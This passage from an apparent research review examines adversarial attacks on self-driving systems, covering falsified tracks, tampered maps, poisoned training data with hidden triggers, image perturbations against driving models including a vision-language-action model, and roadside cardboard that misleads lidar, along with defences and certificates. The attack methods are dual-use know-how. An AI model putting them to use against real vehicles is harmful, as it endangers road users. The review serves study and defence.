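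AutoBot's error was suspiciously constant, staying between 14.47 and 14.49 metres whether the limit was 0.25 or 1 metre and whichever predictor the attack targeted. A path optimized for AutoBot under the 1-metre limit should do more damage than one optimized for ADAPT under the 0.25-metre limit. The errors of FJMP and Wayformer barely changed either. Schumann and colleagues take this as a sign that attacks transfer easily, but much of the increase in error could have come from something all the altered tracks had in common. For example, their method smooths each track while altering it, which might produce inputs that some predictors can't handle. Testing smoothed tracks without an attack would show whether smoothing was the cause.

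ADAPT's results look more like those of a real attack. Its error rose from 1.82 to 1.99 to 2.32 metres as the limit increased, and paths made for other predictors had little effect on it. ADAPT's robustness may therefore be genuine, but the table is poor evidence of how vulnerable the other three predictors are.

### Similar accuracy, different behaviour under attack

*Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* (Mohan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared three models that forecast the self-driving car's own path, a task closer to planning than to forecasting other road users' motion. All three received the same 97 numbers describing the car, its lane and the ten nearest road users. The first was a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain network of fully connected layers, and the second was a transformer with 14 tokens. The third used the same network as the MLP but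 was trained with a method based on inverse reinforcement learning, in which a second network learns to distinguish the model's paths from those of human drivers.

Without an attack, all three models had an ADE and FDE below 0.08 metres at the three junctions tested. FGSM raised ADE by 1.0 to 1.5 metres and FDE by 1.8 to 2.9 metres. The MLP and the transformer had similar results, while the model trained with inverse reinforcement learning had a slightly lower ADE at some junctions but not at others.

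PGD often raised FDE by more than 5 metres, and by nearly 8 in the worst case. The MLP was affected most. The transformer did modestly better in some tests, but Mohan and colleagues describe it as highly vulnerable. The models were almost equally accurate before the attack, so poor training probably does not explain the differences. The experiment is weak evidence that attention is more robust than fully connected layers, and no evidence for or against convolution.

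The size of the errors is harder to interpret because the attack could change every input by up to 0.05, whatever that input measured. A change of 0.05 moves a neighbouring car by 5 centimetres, but if lane curvature is measured per metre, it turns a straight lane into a bend with a radius of 20 metres. A driver told of that bend would plan a different path too. The attack could also alter the numbers that mark whether a road user is present. It therefore tests tampering inside the car's software, which another driver couldn't reproduce.

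### Falsified maps

A predictor that relies on the map depends less on the attacker's driving but is exposed to errors in the map. Bahari and colleagues showed this in 2022 by bending the roads in recorded scenes and moving the vehicles' past tracks to match. In more than 60% of the scenes, they found a realistic bend that made predictors forecast a path off the road. Similar roads exist in real cities, so this is both a failure to cope with unfamiliar places and a weakness that an attacker could exploit.

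In *Robustness of Trajectory Prediction Models Under Map-Based Attacks*, Zheng, Ying and colleagues made changes that are much harder to notice. They assumed that the attacker can alter the map on the server the car downloads it from. Two of the four predictors they attacked, Trajectron++ and AgentFormer, receive the map as an image and process it with a CNN. The other two receive the coordinates of points along each lane. PGP arranges the lanes in a graph and uses attention to add information about nearby road users. LaPred processes each lane as a sequence, with a one-dimensional convolution followed by an LSTM.

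| Predictor | Map input | ADE before | ADE after | FDE before | FDE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | Image, CNN | 2.37 m | 4.43 m | 5.36 m | 11.11 m |
| AgentFormer | Image, CNN | 1.45 m | 2.59 m | 2.86 m | 6.10 m |
| PGP | Lane graph | 0.94 m | 1.61 m | 1.55 m | 3.58 m |
| LaPred | Lane sequences | 1.22 m | 1.73 m | 2.24 m | 3.91 m |

PGD with full knowledge of the predictor raised ADE by 87% for Trajectron++, 79% for AgentFormer, 71% for PGP and 42% for LaPred. Trajectron++ is a graph network and AgentFormer is a transformer, but they process the map image in very similar ways, which probably explains why the attack affected them similarly.

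The attack results don't establish that CNNs on map images are more fragile than networks on lane coordinates, because the attack budgets aren't comparable. Each pixel in the images could change by 3% of the range from black to white, while each coordinate in the lane data could move by up to 1 metre. The images normally contain only the values 0 and 1, so rounding would undo the 3% changes. However, when the attack had to flip whole pixels instead, with a limit of 50, ADE still rose by 46% for Trajectron++ and 59% for AgentFormer.

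The order changed when the attack had no access to gradients. It raised ADE by about 15% for the image-based predictors, less than the 24% for the others, because an image has too many pixels to search efficiently. An image-based map therefore offers some protection against an attacker who can only query the predictor, as large camera images do.

Zheng and colleagues also ran a more controlled test of convolution. They removed the one-dimensional convolution from LaPred, trained it again on the same data and repeated the attack on ten scenes:

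| Version of LaPred | ADE before | ADE after | FDE before | FDE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With convolution | 1.10 m | 1.71 m | 2.04 m | 3.93 m |
| Without convolution | 1.20 m | 2.49 m | 2.26 m | 5.94 m |

The increase in ADE almost doubled, from 55% to 108%. A convolution along the lane combines neighbouring points, so it can average out small zigzags that no real lane would have. The result is decent evidence that one convolutional layer can help against one kind of attack, although it comes from only ten scenes. It doesn't show how a predictor made mainly of convolutions would compare with a transformer.

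None of the attack studies described here compares a raster CNN with a graph network or transformer under matched conditions. A matched test would train a raster CNN like the one Gao and colleagues built on the same scenes as the other network, then attack both with the same altered tracks. The attack would have to alter the vehicle's track before the software draws it as an image, so that both networks face the same physical change. At 25 centimetres per pixel, the image would hide some of the smallest shifts, but an attacker who knew the pixel size could choose shifts that cross a pixel's edge.

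### Poisoned training data

Data poisoning alters a predictor's training data, whereas the map attacks alter the input to a trained predictor. In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds training scenes in which a particular driving pattern, called the trigger, leads to a wrong outcome. The predictor then works normally until a nearby car drives that pattern. Pourkeshavarz, Sabokrou and Rasouli demonstrated this on trajectory predictors in 2024, with triggers and scenes designed to look like natural traffic. Their attack doesn't depend on the victim's architecture, so replacing a CNN with a transformer probably wouldn't prevent it. But the attacker has to get altered recordings into the training set, which is probably easier with a public dataset than with one a company records using its own cars.

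## Closed-loop simulation and physical trials

A wrong detection or forecast causes harm only when a car acts on it. Most of the attacks on detectors and predictors described so far were tested open-loop. In a closed-loop test, the output controls a real or simulated car. The car's movement changes what the sensors record next, so an early mistake can fade or grow.

Tests differ in how much of this loop they include:

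| Test | Self-driving car | Other road users | Sensor data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-loop | Doesn't act on the output | Recorded | Recorded |
| Closed-loop with replay | Simulated | Recorded, so they can't react | Often none, because the planner receives finished tracks |
| Full simulation | Simulated | Simulated or partly replayed | Rendered or generated |
| Physical trial | Real | Real or absent | Real |

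### How an error fades or grows

*Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, states that perception errors "propagate and amplify throughout the system". They can, but tracking, later frames and safety margins can also absorb them.

A tracker usually blends each new measurement $z_t$ with its previous estimate. For the position of a parked car, a simple version is

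$$\hat{p}_t = \hat{p}_{t-1} + g\,(z_t - \hat{p}_{t-1})$$

where $g$ is the weight of the new measurement. If $g$ is 0.3, one detection that is 1 metre off moves the estimate by 0.3 metres. After three correct detections, only 0.1 metres of that error is left. If the false measurement lasts for five frames, however, the estimate is off by 0.83 metres.

An error that remains after tracking may still not change the plan. If the planner leaves 1.5 metres between the car and a parked vehicle, misplacing that vehicle by 0.3 metres may make no difference. The planner also replans several times a second, so the car carries out only the start of a bad plan if the next forecast is correct.

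Steering errors grow quickly if they last. If the front wheels point too far to one side by an angle $\delta$, a car with wheelbase $B$ that has travelled a distance $s$ has drifted sideways by roughly

$$y \approx \frac{\tan\delta}{2B}\,s^2$$

With a steering error of 3.5 degrees, a wheelbase of 2.8 metres and a speed of 10 metres per second, the car drifts about 1 centimetre in a tenth of a second, 1.1 metres in one second and more than 4 metres in two. The drift also changes the camera's view, and unfamiliar views alone threw UniAD and VAD off course in simulator tests by Lin and colleagues. A car that misses a pedestrian for one second also has less distance left for braking when it finally detects them, and it cannot recover that distance.

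### Planners that receive manipulated forecasts

Cao and colleagues tested whether AdvDO, their attack in which a hostile driver misleads a car's motion predictor, could make the car crash. They fed the manipulated forecasts to two planners in 150 nuScenes scenes. One planner is rule-based and keeps the car near the centre of its lane. The other samples possible paths and uses model predictive control (MPC), which repeatedly optimizes the car's movements over a short period ahead.

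In one version of the test, the car followed a single six-second plan. In the other, it replanned every half second, and the attack targeted six forecasts in a row.

| Planner | Outcome | One six-second plan | New plan every half second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | Collision | 26 of 150 | 12 of 150 |
| MPC | Collision | 10 of 150 | 7 of 150 |
| MPC | Left the road | 43 of 150 | 23 of 150 |

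With replanning, the rule-based planner collided less than half as often, and the MPC planner left the road about half as often. Replanning itself probably helped, but it is also harder to mislead several forecasts in a row than one.

The rule-based planner collided more often than the MPC planner because it can't swerve around an oncoming car, but its design keeps it on the road. The MPC planner can swerve, which may have prevented some collisions but also took it off the road in many scenes.

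These counts are hard to interpret because Cao and colleagues don't report how often the planners crashed in the same scenes without an attack. The other vehicles replayed their recorded movements, so they couldn't react to the self-driving car. In one example, a false forecast made the self-driving car stop and the vehicle behind ran into it, whereas a human driver might have braked. The attacker also had unusual advantages, including full knowledge of the predictor and of where every road user would go next.

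The prediction errors from the same study overstate the effect on planning. AdvDO raised ADE by 70% to 85%, but the increase was only 40% to 53% when Cao and colleagues weighted each road user's error by how much it could affect the car's plan. Some of the largest errors were therefore in forecasts that mattered little to the planner. The collision counts aren't broken down by predictor, so they don't show whether the transformer AgentFormer or the graph network Trajectron++ led to more crashes.

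### Hostile traffic around UniAD and VAD

A hostile driver can also cut in front of the car without trying to mislead its predictor. Even a car with perfect perception has to avoid that danger, because the other vehicle is really there. A falsified input represents a scene that doesn't exist, so better perception could in principle remove the danger it creates.

In *Driving in Corner Case*, Geng, Du and colleagues (2025) tested UniAD and VAD against hostile manoeuvres. A simulator moved the vehicles in 500 traffic segments from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. An image generator trained on nuScenes then produced the camera views that the two models received.

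Each segment runs twice. In the first run, the other vehicles replay their recorded movements while the platform records the path of the tested model. Before the second run, a motion predictor proposes 32 paths for one nearby vehicle, and the platform chooses the path with the highest score:

$$\text{score} = p \cdot \left(\gamma^{\,t_c - 1}\right)^{w_c} \cdot e^{-w_J J}$$

Here, $p$ is the path's predicted probability, $t_c$ is the first time step at which the path would hit the tested car's recorded path, and $J$ measures how jerky the predicted path is. The constant $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1, so an earlier collision raises the score. The constants $w_c$ and $w_J$ weight collisions and smoothness. The chosen manoeuvres included cut-ins, sudden braking and conflicts at junctions.

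| Model | Hostile vehicle | Segments completed | Mean route completion | No-collision score | Score for staying on the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | No | 86.7% | 90.5% | 0.892 | 0.976 |
| UniAD | Yes | 39.8% | 67.9% | 0.550 | 0.978 |
| VAD | No | 80.6% | 84.8% | 0.854 | 0.929 |
| VAD | Yes | 40.8% | 64.8% | 0.574 | 0.941 |

(The no-collision score averages over moments in the drive and is better when higher. Subtracting it from 1 doesn't give the share of drives with a crash.)

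UniAD and VAD each failed to complete about 60% of the segments with a hostile vehicle, compared with 13% and 19% without one. Both stayed on the road as reliably as they did without the hostile vehicle. VAD's comfort score, which drops when a car brakes or swerves hard, was also practically unchanged at 1.000, so VAD seems to have made few emergency manoeuvres. In an example from the paper, UniAD planned a slightly evasive path but still collided, while VAD took no evasive action.

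However, the platform searched specifically for paths that would hit the car, and Geng and colleagues don't report whether a good driver could have avoided these collisions. Without results for a human or another planner in the same traffic, it is unclear how bad a 60% failure rate is.

The generated images may also have contributed to the collisions. UniAD's detection mAP was 18.5 on generated versions of nuScenes scenes and 37.9 on the originals. Geng and colleagues attribute the collisions to the hostile manoeuvres instead, and both models drove well on generated images when no vehicle was hostile. But poor detection could matter more when a vehicle suddenly cuts in. The models also made only two decisions per second, which limited how quickly they could react.

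Both models use transformer queries, and the study didn't test a CNN driver in the same traffic. The results are good evidence that these two models handle aggressive drivers badly, but not that their architecture is the reason.

### One perturbation for a whole video

In *UniAda*, Zhang, Keung and colleagues (2026) falsified the camera images instead. They attacked three older end-to-end driving models, using full knowledge of each network. CILR and CILRS are CNNs that learned to steer and accelerate by imitating recorded driving. MotionTransformer uses one ResNet for the camera image and another for the optical flow, a map of how pixels move between frames, then combines the two sets of features with a transformer.

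The attack looks for a single perturbation $\tau$ that works on all $N$ frames of a video clip:

$$\min_{\|\tau\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \sum_{n=1}^{N} \left[\, a_S L_S(x_n + \tau) + a_A L_A(x_n + \tau) \,\right]$$

The losses $L_S$ and $L_A$ fall as the steering and acceleration outputs move in the direction the attacker wants. During the search, the program increases the weight, $a_S$ or $a_A$, of whichever control is lagging. Compared with equal weights, adjusting the weights this way raised the mean steering error of CILRS from 22.2 to 29.2 degrees and hardly changed its speed error.

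| Driver | Network | Clips | Budget (of 255) | Mean steering error | Mean speed error | Frames with steering error above 3.5° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CILRS | CNN | Simulated | 2 | 29.2° | 22.3 km/h | 96.3% |
| CILR | CNN | Simulated | 2 | 25.6° | 19.6 km/h | 90.5% |
| MotionTransformer | CNN and transformer | Real | 5 | 3.5° | 11.0 km/h | 33.5% |

The driving model with a transformer had a much smaller steering error, even though the attacker had a larger budget. But that model had different training data and test clips, and the attack left its optical flow unaltered. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this clean second input may explain its smaller errors. A real attack on the camera would probably alter the optical flow too, because software calculates it from the camera images. The table is therefore very weak evidence that transformers make driving models more robust.

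FGSM was again a poor test of robustness. With the same budget, it changed the steering of CILRS by only 1.0 degree on average.

These tests used clips of only 15 to 66 frames, and no car moved. The steering error is the difference between the model's outputs for the altered and original frames. The researchers measured each perturbation on the same frames they had optimized it for. If a car had started to turn, its camera would have recorded different frames, on which the perturbation might have worked less well. An error of 29 degrees would be disastrous if it lasted a second, but this experiment can't show whether it would last.

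The drift also depends on which angle the model outputs. If the 3.5 degrees for MotionTransformer refer to the front wheels, the car would drift about a metre in one second at the speed used earlier. If they refer to the steering wheel, which typically turns about 15 times as far, the drift would be about 7 centimetres.

### A claimed weakness of transformers

In *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zeng, He and colleagues (2026) argue that end-to-end driving models share a weakness because they contain transformers. The researchers attacked two quite different models. TransFuser processes camera and lidar data with CNNs and combines the resulting features in transformer modules. SimLingo, a vision-language-action model (VLA), passes features from a vision transformer to a language model.

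Their method, Adversarial Flow Matching (AFM), makes small changes to a compressed version of a camera image and uses an image generator to turn the result back into a picture. The changes look smoother and are less visible than the noise from PGD. In simplified form, the attack maximizes

$$\sum_k w_k \left\| F_k(x') - F_k(x) \right\|^2$$

where $F_k(x)$ and $F_k(x')$ are the network's features at position $k$ for the original and altered images. The weights $w_k$ are larger in the lower part of the image, where the road usually is, and at positions that receive a lot of attention.

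The paper says that the attacker only has to know that the target contains a transformer. In its main tests, however, the attacker could use gradients from the target's own transformer, which requires access to that part of the model. Only the transfer tests match the broader claim:

| Attack | Made on SimLingo, tried on TransFuser | Made on TransFuser, tried on SimLingo |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 8.4% | 47.2% |
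| PGD | 8.4% | 50.7% |
| DiffAttack | 12.6% | 48.4% |
| PerC-AL | 3.4% | 45.8% |
| NCF | 8.6% | 45.0% |
| AFM | 12.8% | 46.7% |

An attack counted as successful if the planned path led to a collision, left the road or strayed too far from its lane. AFM succeeded against TransFuser only 12.8% of the time, which hardly supports the claim that any driving system with a transformer is "highly susceptible" to it. The success rates against SimLingo are much higher, but they are suspiciously similar for six methods that alter images in very different ways. SimLingo may perform badly under many kinds of image change, whatever model the attacker used to make them. Testing it with random changes of similar visibility would help to settle this.

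The study also didn't attack a driver built only from CNNs, so it can't show that transformers cause the vulnerability. The formula needs attention only for some of the weights, and the rest would work on any network's features. Zeng and colleagues varied the size of the changes but didn't report a version without the attention weights, so it isn't clear how much attention contributed. CILR and CILRS, which are CNNs, were also easy to mislead with small image changes. A fair test would train a CNN driver and a transformer driver on the same data, attack both with equally visible changes and compare how often they fail.

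The closed-loop results are more informative about the consequences of an attack. Zeng and colleagues ran SimLingo on ten routes in the CARLA driving simulator and applied each attack once every ten frames. The first two columns of results come from recorded daytime images, and the other four come from the closed-loop test.

| Attack | Mean shift of planned path | Successful attacks | Route completed | Off-road rate | Collisions | Routes where the car got stuck |
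|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| FGSM | 2.6 m | 79% | 42% | 15% | 2.7 | 70% |
| PGD | 6.8 m | 95% | 23% | 16% | 2.4 | 70% |
| DiffAttack | 1.7 m | 60% | 5% | 19% | 0.6 | 70% |
| PerC-AL | 2.2 m | 71% | 11% | 26% | 1.4 | 50% |
| NCF | 1.0 m | 32% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 100% |
| AFM | 3.4 m | 87% | 17% | 40% | 1.5 | 60% |

Errors on recorded images poorly predicted how the car behaved in the simulator. NCF, which changes an image's colours, moved the planned path least, yet the car stood still and completed none of its route. PGD moved the planned path twice as far as AFM did, but the car left the road less often under PGD. Zeng and colleagues consider leaving the road more dangerous than standing still, which is reasonable, although a car stopped in moving traffic can also cause a crash.

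With only ten routes, the difference between getting stuck on 60% and 70% of them is one route. PGD also changed the images more visibly than AFM, scoring 0.555 to AFM's 0.956 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical images. A weaker, less visible version of PGD might have done less damage.

Zeng and colleagues applied the attack once every ten frames, which suggests that clean frames in between don't always correct an error. But they call this a "temporal persistence strategy", so the frames in between may not have been entirely clean. Each altered image took about 6.7 seconds to compute. A simulator can pause for that long, but a real car at 50 km/h would travel 93 metres. Zeng and colleagues suggest printing the attack's patterns on roadside objects, but they tested only digital images.

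Zeng and colleagues describe another attack on VLAs, ADvLM, a white-box method whose image changes keep working when the text instruction varies. CAD, which also targets VLAs, uses a substitute model to create misleading content that disrupts the driving model's reasoning.

### Cardboard beside a parked car

An attacker can falsify a track with ordinary objects, without access to the self-driving car's software. In *Enduring, Efficient and Robust Trajectory Prediction Attack in Autonomous Driving* (CVPR 2025), Yu, Han and colleagues study an attacker who parks a car at the roadside and places small pieces of cardboard near it. The cardboard adds lidar points that shift the box that the detector draws around the parked car. The predictor may then forecast that the parked car is pulling out, and the self-driving car may brake suddenly.

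Lou, Zhu and colleagues introduced this approach at the USENIX Security conference in 2024, and their paper's title describes it as the first physical-world attack on trajectory prediction. Their version disturbs only the latest position in the track. Yu and colleagues argue that a predictor can easily filter out a single false position, and that the normal positions before it dilute the effect. Their own version disturbs five frames in a row.

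The comparison covered 50 nuScenes scenes. The attacker knew the predictor in the first two columns of results. The last column shows the results of using the same cardboard positions against AgentFormer, which the attacker had no access to.

| Cardboard positions | Mean change in planned path | Collision rate | Collision rate with AgentFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cardboard | 0 m | 0% | 0% |
| Best of many random positions | 1.0 m | 27% | 14% |
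| Chosen to disturb one frame | 1.2 m | 42% | 28% |
| Chosen to disturb five frames | 2.4 m | 64% | 26% |

The five-frame attack had a more lasting effect than the single-frame attack. Its average collision rate over four successive time steps was 53%, compared with 26% for the single-frame attack. It was also less sensitive to the self-driving car's position. When the self-driving car was just 10 centimetres from the expected point, the single-frame attack no longer brought the parked car's predicted path closer to the self-driving car's planned path. The five-frame attack kept more than half of this effect at 1 metre. Against AgentFormer, however, its collision rate was no higher than that of the single-frame attack.

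These figures come from recorded scenes. Yu and colleagues calculated the lidar points that three cardboard discs, each 20 centimetres across, would reflect, and added them to the recordings. They counted a collision when the two vehicles overlapped at any of six future time steps. Because the attacker's car is parked and the attack changes its predicted path, some of these collisions may be overlaps with that false prediction rather than crashes. The collision rate also ranged from 40% to 70%, with no steady trend, as the discs' diameter changed from 10 to 50 centimetres.

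The clearest physical evidence of a false input causing a dangerous manoeuvre is still the 2019 Tencent test, in which stickers on the road led a Tesla into the oncoming lane. The later traffic-sign trials on production cars measured only whether the cars recognized the signs, not how they drove afterwards.

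## Experiments with defences

Adversarial training is the best-known defence against these attacks. Written as a formula, it solves

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\, \max_{\delta \in C} L(\theta,\, x + \delta,\, y) \,\right]$$

The inner maximization is the attack, which searches for the most damaging permitted change $\delta$ to the input $x$. The outer minimization is ordinary training on the altered input instead of the original. Training usually approximates the inner maximization with a few steps of PGD. Each PGD step takes about as much computation as a normal training step, so two of them roughly triple the total computation. If the attack used in training is weak, the network may learn to withstand only weak attacks.

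Image classifiers based on attention and those based on convolution were about equally robust after adversarial training. Few tests on driving models have been controlled well enough to allow the same comparison.

### Motion predictors trained on attacks

*Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2022) found that standard adversarial training worked poorly on predictors that produce several candidate paths. AgentFormer, for example, draws a random vector and decodes it into a path. Each new draw changes the gradient, so PGD follows inconsistent directions and produces weak attacks. Cao and colleagues replaced the random vector with its average value during the attack, which gave PGD a steady gradient.

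Their method, RobustTraj, also trains on the original tracks and penalizes differences between the network's internal features for the two versions:

$$\min_\theta \; L(\theta, X + \delta, Y) + L(\theta, X, Y) + \beta \, \| f(X + \delta) - f(X) \|$$

Here $X$ is the past track, $Y$ the true future path, $f$ the part of the network that encodes the past, and $\beta$ a weight of 0.1. RobustTraj also adds training tracks from a vehicle model.

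The table gives ADE in metres on nuScenes for the best of five candidate paths. The attack could move each past position by up to 0.5 or 1 metre. The clean scores are for the networks trained with the 0.5-metre limit.

| Predictor | Training | No attack | Attack, 0.5 m | Attack, 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFormer | Ordinary | 1.86 | 5.09 | 8.57 |
| AgentFormer | Standard adversarial training | 2.52 | 3.81 | 6.81 |
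| AgentFormer | RobustTraj | 1.91 | 2.73 | 2.86 |
| Social-GAN | Ordinary | 4.80 | 10.52 | 20.15 |
| Social-GAN | Standard adversarial training | 6.43 | 8.34 | 14.63 |
| Social-GAN | RobustTraj | 4.95 | 5.20 | 6.94 |

At 0.5 metres, RobustTraj reduced AgentFormer's error under attack by 46% and raised its clean error by 3%. For Social-GAN, an older predictor built on recurrent networks, error under attack fell by 51%, with a similar rise in clean error. The benefit therefore doesn't seem to depend on attention, although two predictors are a small sample and neither is a CNN.

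Most of the added robustness came from using a better attack in training. On a smaller version of AgentFormer with the 1-metre limit, changing only this attack lowered the error under attack from 9.20 to 4.35 metres. The other additions lowered it further to 3.82 metres, but they mainly helped by reducing the clean error from 2.55 to 2.11 metres.

Cao and colleagues also connected AgentFormer to a planner. Under attack, the ordinary version led to 10 collisions and the RobustTraj version to none. This is encouraging, but the numbers are small. If the defence had reduced the expected number of collisions only to three, a test would show none about 5% of the time. The attack limited how far each position could move but didn't require the resulting track to be one a car could drive, so the error reductions may not hold against a hostile driver.

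*Semi-supervised Semantics-guided Adversarial Training for Robust Trajectory Prediction* (Jiao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) aims to make the network represent more clearly what an attack changes. Its method, SSAT, compresses the features of the graph network LaneGCN into a few meaningful parts. One part describes the direction of travel as straight, left or right, another describes the time gap to the vehicle in front, and the rest holds the remaining information. If an attack makes the network classify a straight path as a turn, training puts extra weight on correcting that error.

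SSAT reduced the error under attack by 26% to 73% across three datasets and three kinds of attack, according to the paper's main results table, although the text gives 32% as the lower end. The error on unaltered scenes rose by 5% on Apolloscape, 22% on Argoverse and 52% on Argoverse 2. A 52% rise in error in normal traffic would be a serious drawback in a defence against a rare attack. Mixing in more unaltered scenes limited the rise on Argoverse 2 to 35%, but made the predictor somewhat less robust.

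SSAT was most useful against attacks it hadn't been trained on. Jiao and colleagues trained it on attacks that raised the average error, then tested it on attacks that pushed the forecast forwards. The forward error was 1.45 metres with SSAT and 2.66 metres with standard adversarial training. A version of SSAT without the labels for direction and time gap reached 1.49 metres, so the labels added little here. Every defence they compared used LaneGCN's features, so the results don't show whether a transformer or CNN would benefit as much.

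### Random variation and smoother tracks

Zhang and colleagues tested two defences that need less computation alongside their 2022 attack on predictors. They had noticed that acceleration changed unusually often in the altered tracks. One defence, data augmentation, adds random but physically plausible changes to the training tracks. The other smooths each track with a small convolution, which replaces every position with a weighted average of nearby positions.

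Using both defences in training reduced the error under attack by 26% (28% according to the paper's introduction) but raised the error on normal tracks by 11%. In one example, a false forecast of a lane change made the self-driving car brake at 12 m/s², and the defences reduced this to 6 m/s².

The benefit of augmentation and smoothing depended on the predictor. Augmentation reduced the error of Trajectron++ under attack by 24%, probably because this complex network had overfitted its training tracks. Smoothing helped FQA, which relies mainly on the last two positions, by reducing the effect of changes to them. Cao and colleagues found that combining the two on AgentFormer reduced the error under a 0.5-metre attack by 19% but raised the error without an attack by 17%, a much worse trade-off than RobustTraj's.

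Smoothing without retraining raised the normal error by 28% and lowered the error under attack by only 13%. To avoid smoothing every track, Zhang and colleagues first looked for tracks whose acceleration varied too much. This test caught 88% of the altered tracks but flagged 27% of the normal ones. If one track in a thousand were altered, there would be about 300 false alarms for every real detection. That is tolerable when a false alarm only leads to unnecessary smoothing, but it would make the test useless for deciding when to brake.

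### Averaging forecasts over random noise

Randomized smoothing adds random noise to many copies of the input, runs the network on each and combines the outputs. For a classifier, the combined answer is the most frequent class, and a 2019 theorem by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter guarantees that this answer stays the same for any change to the input shorter than

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

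Here, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, $p_A$ is a lower bound on the probability of the most frequent class, $p_B$ is an upper bound on that of the runner-up, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.2 metres and a classifier labels a track "going straight" for 90% of the noisy copies and "turning" for 10%. Then $R = 0.1 \times (1.28 + 1.28)$, or about 0.26 metres.

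In the worst case, a flat boundary separates the two classes. If 90% of the noisy copies fall on the correct side, this boundary must be 1.28 standard deviations of the noise away from the original track, and an attacker has to move the track that far before half of the copies fall on the wrong side. The argument doesn't depend on what is inside the network, so the same formula covers a CNN, a graph network and a transformer, though the probabilities differ because some networks classify noisy inputs more accurately than others.

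For motion predictors, which output positions rather than classes, Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, averaged the forecasts from 20 noisy copies of the input. They measured the error but did not calculate a guarantee. They added noise either directly to the positions or to the acceleration and steering, with the second method producing a track a car could drive. The attack also changed acceleration and steering, which made it realistic.

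These are the ADEs in metres for noise of about 0.25 metres and an attack limit of 1 metre, with smoothing applied only after training:

| Predictor | Dataset | Noise added to | No attack | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | Simulated left turns | Nothing | 0.47 | 2.06 |
| Trajectron++ | Simulated left turns | Positions | 0.47 | 2.02 |
| Trajectron++ | Simulated left turns | Acceleration and steering | 0.64 | 2.56 |
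| Trajectron++ | Roundabouts | Nothing | 0.12 | 6.34 |
| Trajectron++ | Roundabouts | Positions | 0.34 | 2.71 |
| Trajectron++ | Roundabouts | Acceleration and steering | 0.53 | 4.88 |
| ADAPT | Simulated left turns | Nothing | 1.17 | 2.95 |
| ADAPT | Simulated left turns | Positions | 1.42 | 2.72 |
| ADAPT | Simulated left turns | Acceleration and steering | 1.16 | 1.43 |
| ADAPT | Roundabouts | Nothing | 0.54 | 0.75 |
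| ADAPT | Roundabouts | Positions | 1.50 | 1.64 |
| ADAPT | Roundabouts | Acceleration and steering | 0.49 | 0.57 |

Schumann and colleagues conclude that smoothing consistently helps and reduces clean accuracy only slightly. This matches the results for ADAPT with noise on acceleration and steering, but fits Trajectron++ less well. Trajectron++'s error under attack fell by only 2% on the left turns, and its clean error almost tripled on the roundabouts. Training Trajectron++ with noise on acceleration and steering worked much better on the roundabouts. The error under attack fell to 1.10 metres, though the clean error still rose to 0.38 metres.

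The best kind of noise depends on the predictor. ADAPT relates lanes and tracks through attention, while Trajectron++ combines a graph with recurrent networks, but the two differ in too many other ways to attribute the difference in the best noise to attention. The paper doesn't say whether the attack accounted for the smoothing. If it didn't, an attacker who knew about the smoothing could do more damage.

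### Certificates for pedestrian forecasts

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *TrajRS*, used randomized smoothing to calculate guarantees for four pedestrian predictors. They first turned each forecast into a yes-or-no answer by calling it safe if its ADE is below a threshold. If at least a share $p$ of the noisy copies give a safe forecast, the certified radius is

$$R = \sigma \, \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

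which is the classification formula with $p_B = 1 - p_A$. Because $p$ comes from a finite number of samples, TrajRS uses a cautious estimate that should be too high in at most one case in a thousand.

One version of the certificate requires all the predictor's possible paths to be safe. The table shows the certified radius in metres for one pedestrian, with noise of 0.3 metres:

| Predictor | Threshold 2 m | Threshold 3 m | Threshold 4 m | Threshold 5 m |
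|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| MID | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| AgentFormer | None | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| MemoNet | None | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.56 |

With this noise level and 1,000 samples, the largest radius that can be certified is about 0.73 metres. Trajectron++ and MID reached it, but AgentFormer did not. MID and AgentFormer both contain transformers, so using a transformer doesn't explain the difference between them. Results from a single pedestrian also can't establish a ranking of the models.

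The other version requires only the best of 20 candidate paths to be safe. Zhang and colleagues tested it on 500 samples per dataset, with a 2-metre threshold for tracks measured in metres. More noise allowed larger certified radii but affected clean accuracy differently across the models. When the noise rose from 0.1 to 1 metre, the ADE of Trajectron++ fell slightly from 0.28 to 0.26 metres, while AgentFormer's rose from 0.14 to 0.41 and MemoNet's from 0.23 to 0.59.

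The radius in these certificates covers the combined length of all changes to the tracks. If an attacker moves all eight past positions of one pedestrian equally, a radius of 0.73 metres covers only 0.26 metres per position. Within the radius, the theorem guarantees only that at least half of the noisy copies still give a safe forecast.

A threshold of 2 metres is also generous for a pedestrian at the kerb, because a forecast with that much error could place the person on the pavement instead of in the car's lane. In the best-of-20 version, the planner doesn't know which candidate is safe. Most importantly, the calculation compares forecasts with the path the pedestrian actually took, so it can certify a recorded scene but not a forecast made while driving. The certificate doesn't cover a missed pedestrian, a falsified map or the car's response to the forecast.

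### Detectors trained on patches and noise

Adversarial training of a 3D detector takes a lot of computation because every attack step processes images from several cameras. *Adv3D* (2023) reduces the computation by generating an adversarial pattern in advance and pasting it into 30% of the training images. This solves the inner maximization once instead of repeating it as the detector changes, so the detector might learn to recognize that pattern without becoming robust to new ones.

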